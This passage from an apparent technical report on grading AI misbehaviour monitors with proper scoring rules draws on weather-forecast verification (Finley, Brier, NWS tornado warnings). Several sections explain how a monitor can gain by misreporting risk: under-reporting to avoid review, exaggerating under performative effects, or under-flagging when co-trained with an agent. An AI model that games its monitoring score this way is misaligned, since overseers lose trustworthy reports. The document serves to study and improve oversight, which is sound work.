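Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures are uninformative. Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of all attacks that lead to action, which is about half if a company monitors 90% of outputs, 80% of the attacks in them reach a reviewer and reviewers escalate 70% of those.

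It would be useful to add a false-alarm rate to the list, because outsiders need it to work out how often a flag is right. Companies could publish the share of ordinary traffic that their monitors flag, which is close to the false-alarm rate when misbehaviour is rare.

### Likelihood ratios, several base rates and ranges

A monitor could report a likelihood ratio instead of a probability, since the ratio stays the same when the base rate changes. Monitor A's three groups have likelihood ratios of 0.087, 4.6 and 130. Each team multiplies the ratio by the odds at its own base rate and converts the result to a probability. A ratio of 130 gives a probability of 60% where 1.14% of transcripts are bad and 11.5% where 0.1% are. To grade such a monitor, the developer converts its ratios into probabilities at a stated base rate and applies a proper score.

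However, a reviewer who reads "130 times as common among bad transcripts" may assume the transcript is bad when the chance of that is 11.5%. Reporting likelihood ratios also requires a monitor that distinguishes degrees of suspicion. METR found that its monitors, which scored transcripts from 0 to 10, rarely used the scores between those two extremes, and a monitor like that provides little more than two likelihood ratios.

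A developer who doesn't know the base rate in deployment can publish scores at several possible rates. The choice of rate can greatly affect the comparison, even between well-calibrated monitors. The table compares A with the two monitors that each recognise only one group, after correcting their reports to each base rate. It shows how much of the Brier penalty for always reporting the base rate each monitor removes.

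| Monitor | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1.14% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 70% | 33% | 6.2% |
| Low-group monitor | 69% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| High-group monitor | 35% | 31% | 6.0% |

On a half-and-half test set, the low-group monitor nearly matches A and removes twice as much of the penalty as the high-group monitor. At the two lower base rates, the high-group monitor nearly matches A instead. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score on the half-and-half test set would therefore reject the monitor with the better Brier score in deployment. If one monitor scores better at every plausible base rate, the developer can choose it without knowing the exact rate.

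For a single transcript, uncertainty about the base rate can be expressed as a range. If the likelihood ratio is 9 and the base rate is between 0.1% and 2%, the chance of misbehaviour is between 0.9% and 16%. That may be precise enough, since a company that reviews every transcript above 0.5% would review this one anywhere in that range.

Ranges are harder to score than probabilities because a monitor that can choose how wide to make its range can always report "0% to 100%" and never be wrong. The developer can prevent this by fixing a base rate for each end of the range and scoring each end as a probability at that base rate.

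The range should also allow for doubt about the likelihood ratio. If real misbehaviour showed the evidence only a third as often as the staged cases did, the ratio would be 3 instead of 9. A range that allows for this would run from 0.3% to 16%, which includes the 0.5% threshold, so the company can't tell whether the review is worthwhile. More staged cases of the same kind won't resolve this doubt, and neither will reviewing only flagged transcripts, because that doesn't show what the monitor misses.

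## Scoring when labels are missing, doubtful or changed by the monitor

Proper scores reward honesty when somebody learns each outcome and the report affects only the score. A developer can usually meet both conditions on a test set, but either can fail in deployment. A false report can then score better than an honest one, even under the Brier score.

### When reviewers read only the flags

Suppose a company reviews a transcript only if the monitor reports 50% or more, and applies the Brier penalty only to reviewed transcripts. If the monitor's estimate of the probability of misbehaviour is 60%, reporting it honestly has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 40% avoids the review and so the penalty. A monitor trained this way would learn to report less than 50% whenever its estimate was below 100%.

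Counting unreviewed transcripts as benign doesn't help, because a report of 0% then gets no penalty. Replacing the penalty with a reward reverses the incentive. If each reviewed transcript scores 1 minus the Brier penalty and unreviewed ones score 0, a report of 50% scores 0.75 whatever the outcome, so the monitor does best by flagging everything.

Reviewing only the transcripts a monitor rates high also inflates its measured detection rate. With Monitor A, reviewers read the 100 transcripts in the high group and find 60 cases. They know of no others, so the detection rate appears to be 100%, but it is really 60 out of 114, or 53%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors tend to order the definitive examination mainly for patients who tested positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. For each test result, it calculates the share of verified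 patients who have the disease and applies that share to all patients with that result. The correction needs some verified patients among those who tested negative, and it assumes that the choice of whom to verify depended only on recorded facts.

### Reviewing a random share of the rest

The company can meet both conditions by reviewing a random 5% of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts and counting each reviewed transcript 20 times. If the monitor believes 60% and reports 40%, its expected penalty is now 0.05 × 20 × 0.28 = 0.28, which is higher than the 0.24 for an honest report. Without the weight of 20, the expected penalty for the false report would be only 0.014, so the monitor would do better by reporting 40%. The monitor must also be unable to predict which transcripts the company will review.

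The weights make the score noisy. The unflagged transcripts contain 54 expected cases, so a sample of 495 contains about 2.7 on average. The estimated detection rate is 75% if the sample contains one case, 50% if it contains three and 33% if it contains six. About 6% of samples contain none, and the detection rate then looks perfect again.

Monitor A's expected Brier score is 0.0076, and each case in the sample adds almost 0.002 to the score. The score's standard deviation is 0.0030, compared with 0.0007 if the company reviewed everything. The log score can change even more. Its expected value is 0.032, and one sampled case from the low group adds 0.014 to the score.

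A developer can reduce this noise without doing more reviews. Reviewing 21% of the middle group and 3.4% of the low group, with weights to match, also takes 495 reviews but cuts the sampling noise by a third. Comparing monitors on the same sample also helps, because they mostly miss the same cases. Sampling then adds only about 0.0002 to the noise in the gap between A and C, which is 0.0037.

The sample costs $24,750 at $50 a review, five times as much as reviewing the flags. Checking rarely and penalising lies heavily would be cheaper, and *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies this approach for agents that report their own competence. It works if checks catch every lie and honest agents always pass. When checks are noisy, honest agents sometimes fail and are penalised, so the paper turns to proper scoring rules instead. Checks on monitors are always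 noisy, because no single outcome can prove that a report of 5% was false.

### Scoring only the known incidents

After a serious incident, people ask whether the monitor predicted it. A developer who grades monitors only on such incidents gets the following Brier scores.

| Monitor | All 10,000 transcripts | The 114 bad transcripts only |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.0076 | 0.52 |
| B (exaggerates) | 0.0274 | 0.18 |
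| C (always 1.14%) | 0.0113 | 0.98 |
| Always 100% | 0.9886 | 0 |

The worst monitor overall gets a perfect score, and B beats A. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* for forecasts of disasters and financial crises. If critics look only at forecasts that preceded a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were acquitted three years later.

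Milder versions of the same mistake have milder effects. If a developer multiplies a proper score by a weight *w*₁ on bad transcripts and *w*₀ on benign ones, the best report is

*w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)).

Counting bad transcripts ten times because they matter more makes a monitor report 34% when its estimate is 5%. Such weights are right when the test set's base rate differs from that in deployment, but they distort the monitor's reports when the test set is representative.

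Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knows everything knowable about a quantity, and an "extremist" who knows as much but always adds a large amount to the forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster had a log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. This reversal disappeared when the quantity was easy to predict. Similarly, an incident-only test would put a monitor at little disadvantage if it could nearly always tell bad transcripts from benign ones, but few monitors can.

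Sorting transcripts by outcome can mislead even when no score is computed. Monitor A is honest on both bad and benign transcripts, but its average report is 34% on the bad ones, which looks too low, and 0.8% on the benign ones, which looks slightly too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by outcome creates this appearance of bias. Reliability diagrams sort by report instead because that avoids the problem.

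A developer who cares most about severe incidents can still emphasise them. Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scores that give more weight to certain thresholds of the predicted quantity and use the same weights for every case. For example, a monitor that forecasts the cost of an agent's actions could receive a Brier penalty for its probability that the cost exceeds $1 million, on all transcripts and not just the expensive ones. A weighted score may not be necessary, though, because in some of their simulations the ordinary log score distinguished correct forecasts from flawed ones better than scores that concentrated on extremes.

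### Labels that may be wrong

Often the verdict comes from a hurried reviewer or another language model. Let *a* be the labeller's false-alarm rate and *m* its miss rate. If the monitor believes *q*, the chance of a "bad" label is

*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*q*.

A proper score computed from these labels rewards the monitor for reporting that number instead of *q*. The number exceeds *q* by *a* − (*a* + *m*)*q*, so the reports are too high when *q* is small and too low when it is large. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, the reports that score best on average are as follows.

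| Group | Chance of misbehaviour | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Middle | 5% | 5.9% |
| High | 60% | 48.8% |

The reports imply 289 cases, but there are 114. A company that reviews everything above 0.5% would now review all 10,000 transcripts. The order of the groups is still right, so AUROC would not show the problem.

If the developer knows the two error rates, the score can correct for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, borrow a method from machine learning with noisy labels. Where S(*r*, 1) and S(*r*, 0) are the ordinary penalties for a bad and a benign transcript, the corrected penalties are

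[(1 − *a*) S(*r*, 1) − *m* S(*r*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *m*) for a "bad" label and

[(1 − *m*) S(*r*, 0) − *a* S(*r*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *m*) for a "benign" label.

For a report of 5%, the correction changes the Brier penalty from 0.9025 to 1.133 when the label is "bad" and from 0.0025 to −0.021 when it is "benign". A benign transcript gets the right label 98% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.98 × (−0.021) + 0.02 × 1.133. With unrounded penalties this equals 0.0025, exactly the penalty under the true label. The expected penalty for a bad transcript also matches the one under its true label, so the corrected score is strictly proper whenever the original is.

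The score is again accurate on average but noisier. On the 10,000 transcripts, the standard deviation of A's Brier score rises from 0.0007 to 0.0019. As *a* + *m* approaches 1, the labels carry less and less information and the noise grows without limit.

### Where the error rates come from

*Replication Markets* (2020), which covers a project that scored forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate, describes finding a substitute label with known error rates as the remaining challenge. This is harder when misbehaviour is rare. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 2% but it is really 2.1%, the monitor gets its best expected corrected score by reporting 0.23% for the low group, more than twice the true figure. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.9%, the best report is zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 20,000 benign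 transcripts with reliable verdicts.

Liu and Chen's method estimates the error rates without any reliable verdicts. Three raters label the same transcripts, and the developer counts how many a given rater, a given pair and all three call "bad". With the error rates above, those counts would be about 289, 77 and 58 of the 10,000 transcripts. The three counts determine the base rate and both error rates, as long as the developer knows whether the base rate is above or below 50%. In Liu and Chen's tests on human judgements and forecasts, the resulting scores came close to those that used the true answers.

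The method assumes that the raters make mistakes independently. Three copies of one language model would mostly agree, including when they were wrong. If they always agreed, the equations would give error rates of zero.

The correction also assumes that the labeller's errors don't depend on the monitor's input. Suppose all the labeller's false alarms fall in the middle group, perhaps because the labeller and the monitor both tend to mistake the same harmless commands for misbehaviour. The overall false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the rate in that group is 23%. The corrected score would then reward reporting 31% for the middle group, whose true risk is 5%, and 0% for the low group. Shared errors like these are especially likely when the monitor and the labeller are built from the same model.

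Improving the labels is usually better than relying on the formula. Careful reviewers could check all 289 "bad" labels for about $14,500. This would remove the false alarms and leave only the misses, so the best reports would be 0.08%, 4% and 48%. Each would be 20% too low, and dividing by 0.8 would correct it.

Some labels are doubtful because the question is vague. Reviewers who agree on everything an agent did may disagree about whether it knowingly broke a rule. The developer can define the event as the majority verdict of three reviewers. An honest monitor then reports the chance of that verdict, and anyone who uses the number needs to know that this is what it means.

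### When the report decides which outcome people see

A company may use a monitor's reports to choose between actions, and then see only the chosen action's result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, that also applies to monitors. Suppose one version of an agent cheats on a task 50% of the time and another 75% of the time, and the company runs whichever version the monitor rates as less risky.

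If the monitor is honest, the company runs the better version, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the monitor reports 80% for the better version and 75% for the other, the company runs the worse one. The expected penalty falls to 0.19, because an agent that cheats 75% of the time is easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the 80% was false, since the better version never runs.

Randomising the choice removes this incentive. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a theorem by Yiling Chen and colleagues that a market that uses forecasts to make a decision is strictly proper only if every possible action has some chance of being taken. The score must also divide the penalty by the probability of the action taken. If the company runs the version with the lower reported risk 90% of the time and the other version 10%, the expected penalty is the sum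 of the penalties for both reports, which is 0.44 for the honest pair and 0.53 for the false one. Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), as long as they trust that none of them is zero. The weighted random review of unflagged transcripts works the same way, with reviewing as the action and 5% as its probability.

Randomising is harder to accept when the action is to stop a dangerous agent. If a company lets a random 5% of flagged agents continue instead of blocking them, and each of those has a 60% chance of doing $10,000 of harm, the expected cost is $300 per flagged agent. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several alternatives, including scoring the monitor on an outcome that is fixed before the decision. A monitor could report the chance that the transcript so far contains misbehaviour. Reviewers can check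 this whether or not the company blocks the agent, but their check doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

Another option is to reward the monitor for the result of the decision. It earns 1 point if the agent doesn't cheat, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty). On average, the honest monitor earns 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 points and the dishonest one 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the multiplier, here 0.2, is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, here 0.25. The reward for the result makes the monitor recommend the right action, and the small proper score makes it honest about the risk of that action. It can still misreport the risk of the other action, as long as this doesn't change the choice.

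### When the report changes the risk itself

Sometimes no report can be correct. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of misbehaving if it continues, and the company blocks any agent with a report of 50% or more. Any report of 50% or more is wrong because the block reduces the chance to zero, and any lower report is wrong because the agent continues and the chance is 60%. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by asking for the chance of misbehaviour if the agent continued, which is 60% whatever the company does. To check such forecasts, the company still needs to let some randomly chosen agents continue when it would normally block them.

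A report can also shift the risk gradually. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report honest if it equals the reporter's belief once the report has had its effect. Suppose a report of 30% would come true, but every extra percentage point brings closer supervision that lowers the chance of misbehaviour by half a point. A report of 35% then reduces the chance to 27.5%. Its expected Brier penalty is

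(0.35 − 0.275)² + 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.205,

while the honest report of 30% has a penalty of 0.21. The monitor gains by exaggerating because the extra supervision makes the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for almost every smooth relationship between reports and outcomes, the best-scoring report isn't honest unless it lies at the edge of the scale. For the Brier score, their analysis implies that if the risk changes by *s* for each unit of change in the report, the best report *r* exceeds the resulting risk by *s*(*r* − ½). In the example, the excess is −0.5 × (0.35 − 0.5), or 0.075.

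Rare events are especially vulnerable because the reported probabilities are far from 50%. Suppose a transcript has a 0.1% risk, and each extra percentage point in the report lowers that risk by only 0.01 points. The best report under the Brier score is about 0.6%, six times too high. Under the log score it is about 0.107%, so the log score nearly eliminates the problem here. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scores can make the error as small as a developer likes, but only by penalising some misreports vastly more than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee this.

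*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of scores that discourages it in a model with audits.

Changing the training method is simpler than designing a new score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcomes fixed while adjusting the reports, then collecting new outcomes and repeating. Once the reports stop changing between rounds, they are honest, because the monitor never gains by influencing the world at any step. Training on recorded transcripts fits this pattern, since a new report can't change an old outcome. Reinforcement learning during live deployment breaks the pattern if the reward depends on outcomes that the reports helped cause.

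### Monitors with something else to gain

A monitor may also receive a reward for its report that is unrelated to accuracy. Lovén and colleagues calculate that a small, smooth bonus shifts the best report by the slope of the bonus divided by the curvature of the proper score. The curvature is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) for the log score. The earlier bonus of 0.1 times the report turned a belief of 5% into a report of 10% under the Brier score, but under the log score the report would be about 5.5%.

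A bonus for crossing a threshold has a sharper effect. Suppose a monitor receives the Brier penalty and a bonus of 0.01 for any report of 50% or more. If its belief *q* is below 50%, reporting 50% adds (0.5 − *q*)² to its expected penalty, so the monitor does this for every belief between 40% and 50%. With a bonus of 0.04, it does so for every belief between 30% and 50%. Its reports therefore cluster at the threshold, where they matter most.

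Lovén and colleagues tested this with a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 100 questions. They drew up to 32 answers to each question and calculated a confidence for each answer from the probabilities of its words. They then selected the answer that scored best when the Brier penalty was combined with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. With no bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking the first one. With the largest bonus, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus.

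Reported confidences also clustered just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. On questions that the model usually got wrong, 66% of the selected confidences were between 0.7 and 0.8 when the threshold was 0.7, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern. The experiment selected among answers and didn't train the models, so it shows how selection alone can change the reported confidences.

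Detecting exaggeration from outcomes takes many labelled transcripts. By the bound in the same paper, about 2,400 are enough to detect reports that are five percentage points too high, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. Halving the exaggeration quadruples that number.

A company that knows the size of the bonus can raise its threshold to offset it. If it wants to act on beliefs above 50% and the bonus is 0.01, it can set the threshold at 60%. Reporting 60% is then worthwhile only for monitors whose belief is at least 50%. The company makes the right decisions, but it can no longer tell a belief of 50% from one of 60%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes another fix, which is to compensate the reporter for its stake in the decision.

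Lovén and colleagues propose giving the job of reporting to a separate model, which receives the same evidence and is rewarded only with the proper score. A misbehaviour monitor already has this role, but it can lose its independence if a developer trains it together with the agent and rewards both for finished tasks. Every flag that interrupts a task then reduces the monitor's reward, so the monitor gains by reporting a lower probability of misbehaviour than it estimates.

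## How weather services score their forecasts

Weather forecasters faced many of these problems long before AI monitors existed. They have scored forecasts of rare, damaging events since the 1880s. Under the first measure they used, a forecaster who never predicted such an event scored better than one who tried to forecast it.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had predicted whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results in one table.

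| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the share of forecasts that were correct, which was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. By this measure Finley scored lower than a forecaster with no information, even though he had predicted more than half of the tornadoes.

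Gilbert proposed ignoring the easy cases, when no tornado was forecast and none occurred. That left 123 occasions, and Finley correctly forecast a tornado on 28 of them, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. Some of those hits could have been luck. If Finley had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random, 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, would have been right. Gilbert subtracted this number from both the hits and the total, which gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.216.

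The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made a share *i* of the forecasts and a random one made the rest. The infallible forecaster detects every tornado and raises no false alarms, while the random one warns equally often whether or not a tornado is coming. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate therefore cancels the random forecaster's contribution and leaves *i*. For Finley's forecasts, *i* is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

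The three measures also set very different thresholds for when a forecaster with Finley's record should issue one more warning. Under Peirce's measure, a hit adds 1/51 to the score and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so the warning is worthwhile if the chance of a tornado exceeds about 1.8%.

| Measure | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado | A warning helps if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
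| Share correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | 50% |
| Gilbert's | 0.216 | 0 | about 19% |
| Peirce's | 0.523 | 0 | about 1.8% |

Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time, which was often enough to make them worthwhile under Gilbert's and Peirce's measures but not under Finley's own. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another measure, which gave a score of 0.142. Doolittle later rejected all such measures, writing that it was worthless to average the results for two such different kinds of forecast and that correcting for chance only made this harder to see.

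A yes-or-no forecast doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought a tornado was. Whoever chooses how to score these forecasts therefore also chooses the threshold for warning, even though a farmer and a railway might need different thresholds.

### From yes or no to probabilities

Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950, after more than half a century of arguments over how to verify forecasts. He doubted that a scoring system could in general avoid tempting forecasters to game it, but thought it could if the forecasts were probabilities.

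Brier also compared 85 probability forecasts of rain with what happened.

| Forecast chance of rain | 0–19% | 20–39% | 40–59% | 60–79% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it rained | 7% | 10% | 29% | 40% | 50% |

The forecasters ranked the occasions well but overstated most of the probabilities, much as Monitor B does. Brier attributed some of their criticism of the score to disappointment that they could rarely predict rain with confidence.

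Later forecasters did far better. The US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965, and they have since shown excellent calibration over many years (Wilks, *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*). *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts weather forecasters with foreign policy experts, who were generally overconfident. When forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They learn whether it rained within a day or so, hundreds of times a year, and this feedback may have improved their calibration as much as any scoring rule.

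The meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out in 1966 how far to trust the new probabilities before much feedback had arrived. Wilks describes the method, which treats initial trust in a forecaster as if it were a number of past forecasts, *L*, that had all been perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster then reports *r* on *n* occasions and the event happens *k* times, the best estimate of the true chance is

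(*Lr* + *k*) / (*L* + *n*).

Epstein gave his trust in the rain forecasts about as much weight as ten past forecasts. If a company trusted a new monitor to the same degree and then found misbehaviour in three of ten transcripts rated at 60%, it would treat the next 60% rating as (6 + 3)/20, or 45%. If it found misbehaviour in 30 of 100 such transcripts, it would treat the next 60% rating as 33%.

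The technical meaning of hedging also comes from weather forecasting. Jolliffe and Stephenson trace it to a 1967 paper by Allan Murphy and Epstein, which defines hedging as giving a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% is hedging if they say "it will rain", but not if they say "70%". In everyday usage, by contrast, any answer short of yes or no can sound like a hedge.

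### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes between consistency, quality and value. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's judgement, quality is how well forecasts match observations, and value is the benefit people gain from using the forecasts.

Consistency, which this reference calls honesty, is the only one of the three that forecasters fully control. It is also the hardest for anyone else to check, since that requires access to the forecasters' judgement. Murphy showed by example that inconsistency lowers both quality and value. He also warned that when a single number is used to measure quality, a better score doesn't always mean more value. For example, monitor C has a better Brier score than monitor B, but B is far more useful to a team that acts at a 2% threshold.

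A forecast's value depends on what the user could have done without it. Wilks uses the simplest model of this, in which a user can pay to avoid a larger loss, as the company can by spending $50 on a review that may catch a $10,000 case. If the company knew only the base rate of 1.14%, it would review all 10,000 transcripts and gain $640,000 on average after costs. With Monitor A it reviews 1,000 and gains $1 million, so the monitor is worth $360,000. If reviews cost only $5, the threshold for reviewing a transcript would be 0.05%. The company would then review everything with or without A, so the monitor would be worth nothing, even though its reports would be just as honest and accurate.

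The same model shows why forecasters should report probabilities instead of decisions. Wilks credits Irving Gringorten with using an equivalent model in 1950 to argue for separating the forecaster's job from the decision maker's. The forecaster then doesn't need to know anyone's costs.

### Skill scores and unskilled forecasts

A Brier score of 0.0076 means little to most readers, so weather services often convert it to a skill score:

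skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of a reference forecast).

The usual reference forecast is climatology, the event's long-term frequency, which corresponds to Monitor C's constant report. Measured against it, Monitor A's skill is 33%, C's is zero and B's is −143%.

The conversion can make a proper score improper. If the reference frequency comes from earlier data, the divisor is fixed and honest reports still score best on average. But analysts usually take the frequency from the sample they are scoring, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note. The divisor then depends on the outcomes, and honest reports may no longer score best.

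Suppose a test set of 1,000 transcripts contains one blatant case of misbehaviour, 998 plainly benign transcripts and one to which the monitor assigns a 50% chance of misbehaviour. If that last transcript is bad, the sample base rate is 0.2% and the reference score is about 0.002. If it is benign, they are 0.1% and about 0.001. An error of a given size therefore lowers the skill score half as much when the transcript is bad, so the monitor gets the best expected skill by understating the risk and reporting 33% instead of 50%.

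The distortion fades as the number of bad transcripts grows. With 114 other bad transcripts in a set of 10,000, the best report would be 49.8%. A large test set can still produce the distortion if nearly all its transcripts are benign, because the divisor's stability depends on the number of bad ones. On any single test set, skill ranks monitors in the same order as the Brier score, since they all have the same divisor. The distortion becomes a problem when developers average skill over many small sets or train monitors on it.

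Gandin and Murphy proposed in 1992 that a skill score should give all unskilled forecasts of a given type, such as constant forecasts, the same expected score. They called this property equitability. Gilbert's and Peirce's measures have it for constant yes-or-no forecasts, since they give a score of zero to both "always a tornado" and "never a tornado".

Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that equitability conflicts with honesty for probability forecasts. Their proof covers additive scores, which average a separate penalty for each forecast. As shown earlier, when a report *r* rises slightly, a proper score must raise the penalty for a benign transcript and lower the penalty for a bad one at rates in the ratio *r* to 1 − *r*. Suppose a monitor reports the same *r* for every transcript, and a fraction *b* of the transcripts are bad. Equitability requires the monitor's expected penalty to be the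 same for every *r*, so the two rates must always be in the ratio *b* to 1 − *b*. The first ratio changes with *r* and the second doesn't, so no additive score can be both proper and equitable.

Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety the more fundamental of the two. But under a proper score, unskilled forecasts don't all get the same expected score. At a base rate of 1.14%, always reporting 1.14% has an expected Brier score of 0.0113, and always reporting 5% has one of 0.0128. Reporting 100% for a random 1.14% of transcripts and 0% for the rest scores 0.0225. A monitor that scores 0.015 beats the random forecast but loses to the constant 1.14%, so calling it skilful would be misleading. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled one.

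### What weather services publish

Modern services get many of their probabilities from ensembles, which run a weather model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. If 5 of 25 runs produce heavy rain, the raw forecast is 20%. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has appointed the Japan Meteorological Agency to collect standard scores for these systems every month. The agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) sets out the format for 13 forecasting centres.

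Each centre reports the error of its ensemble's average forecast, how far the runs spread around that average, and how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal correlates with the observed one. It also supplies reliability tables and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole distribution. All centres use the same climatology to define normal. They must verify the ensemble as they use it, but before any recalibration, so that the comparison is between the forecasting systems themselves.

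Reliability tables contain counts for each possible number of runs, which anyone can use to draw a reliability diagram or calculate a Brier score. A sample table in the guideline covers one-day forecasts of unusually high pressure, more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal, in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in October 2003. Such pressure occurred in about 5.5% of cases.

| Runs that forecast the event | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
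|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0% | 4% | 20% | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| Observed frequency | 0.04% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 30% | 65% | 97% |

The ensemble separated the cases very well but overstated most of the probabilities. Anyone with this table could recalibrate the system without further help from the agency that built it. A company could publish the same kind of table for a monitor without revealing any transcripts.

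National weather services keep longer lists of measures. *ensamble products verification*, from the Italian forecasting centre COMET, includes the Brier score, Murphy's breakdown of it into three terms, skill scores, the area under the ROC curve, reliability diagrams and confidence intervals.

### US tornado warnings after 2012

Tornado warnings are still yes-or-no forecasts, and their record shows what can happen when an organisation tries to reduce one kind of error. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined US warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds by the early 2000s, stayed near that level for a decade, and then dropped.

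| Year | Warned in advance | Warned after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2013 | 52.8% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2015 | 52.5% | 12.6% | 34.9% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

For tornadoes with advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

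Brooks and Correia found that in 2012 the default length of a warning went from 45 minutes to 30, and forecasters apparently began to require stronger evidence before warning. The second change followed calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado, then fell from near 75%.

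Brooks and Correia separate skill from caution with a model in which each weather situation gives the forecaster some amount of evidence. Situations that produce tornadoes give more evidence on average than those that don't, but the two distributions overlap. Skill is the distance between the distributions, and caution is the amount of evidence at which the forecaster warns. The record after 2012 fits a change in caution with almost no change in skill.

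The model also gives a rough idea of the trade-off between missed tornadoes and false alarms. The calculation covers 1,000 situations that forecasters consider and uses the model's assumption that one in ten produces a tornado. The other inputs are the average shares of tornadoes warned of in advance in 2008–2011 and 2012–2016, and the earlier false-alarm ratio of 75%.

| | Warned in advance, out of 100 tornadoes | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
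|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | 66 | 198 | 75% |
| From 2012, with the same skill | 53 | 120 | 69% |

With the new threshold, forecasters would have issued 91 fewer warnings, of which 13 would have been correct and 78 false alarms. This is an improvement only if a missed warning does less harm than six false alarms. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of these harms, so nobody had established whether the new threshold was better or worse than the old one.

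The fall from 70% to 50% may have done less harm than it appears, since the lost warnings were mostly for weak tornadoes. Brooks and Correia also cite earlier research which found that lead times of up to about 15 minutes reduce deaths, while longer ones bring little or no further benefit.

Forecasters seem to have responded to a change in which error people complained about, and the whole service did so within a year or two. The evidence for this cause is good but circumstantial. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which faced no similar pressure over false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012, and the official scoring method did not change that year either.

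### Targets that pull against each other

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) is an outside review of the tornado programme, published by the Commerce Department's Inspector General. The service has three annual targets: a detection rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. It met the false-alarm target in nine of the twelve years reviewed and missed the other two targets in all twelve. The reviewers could not determine the cause of the decline, though they noted that Brooks and Correia's explanation fits.

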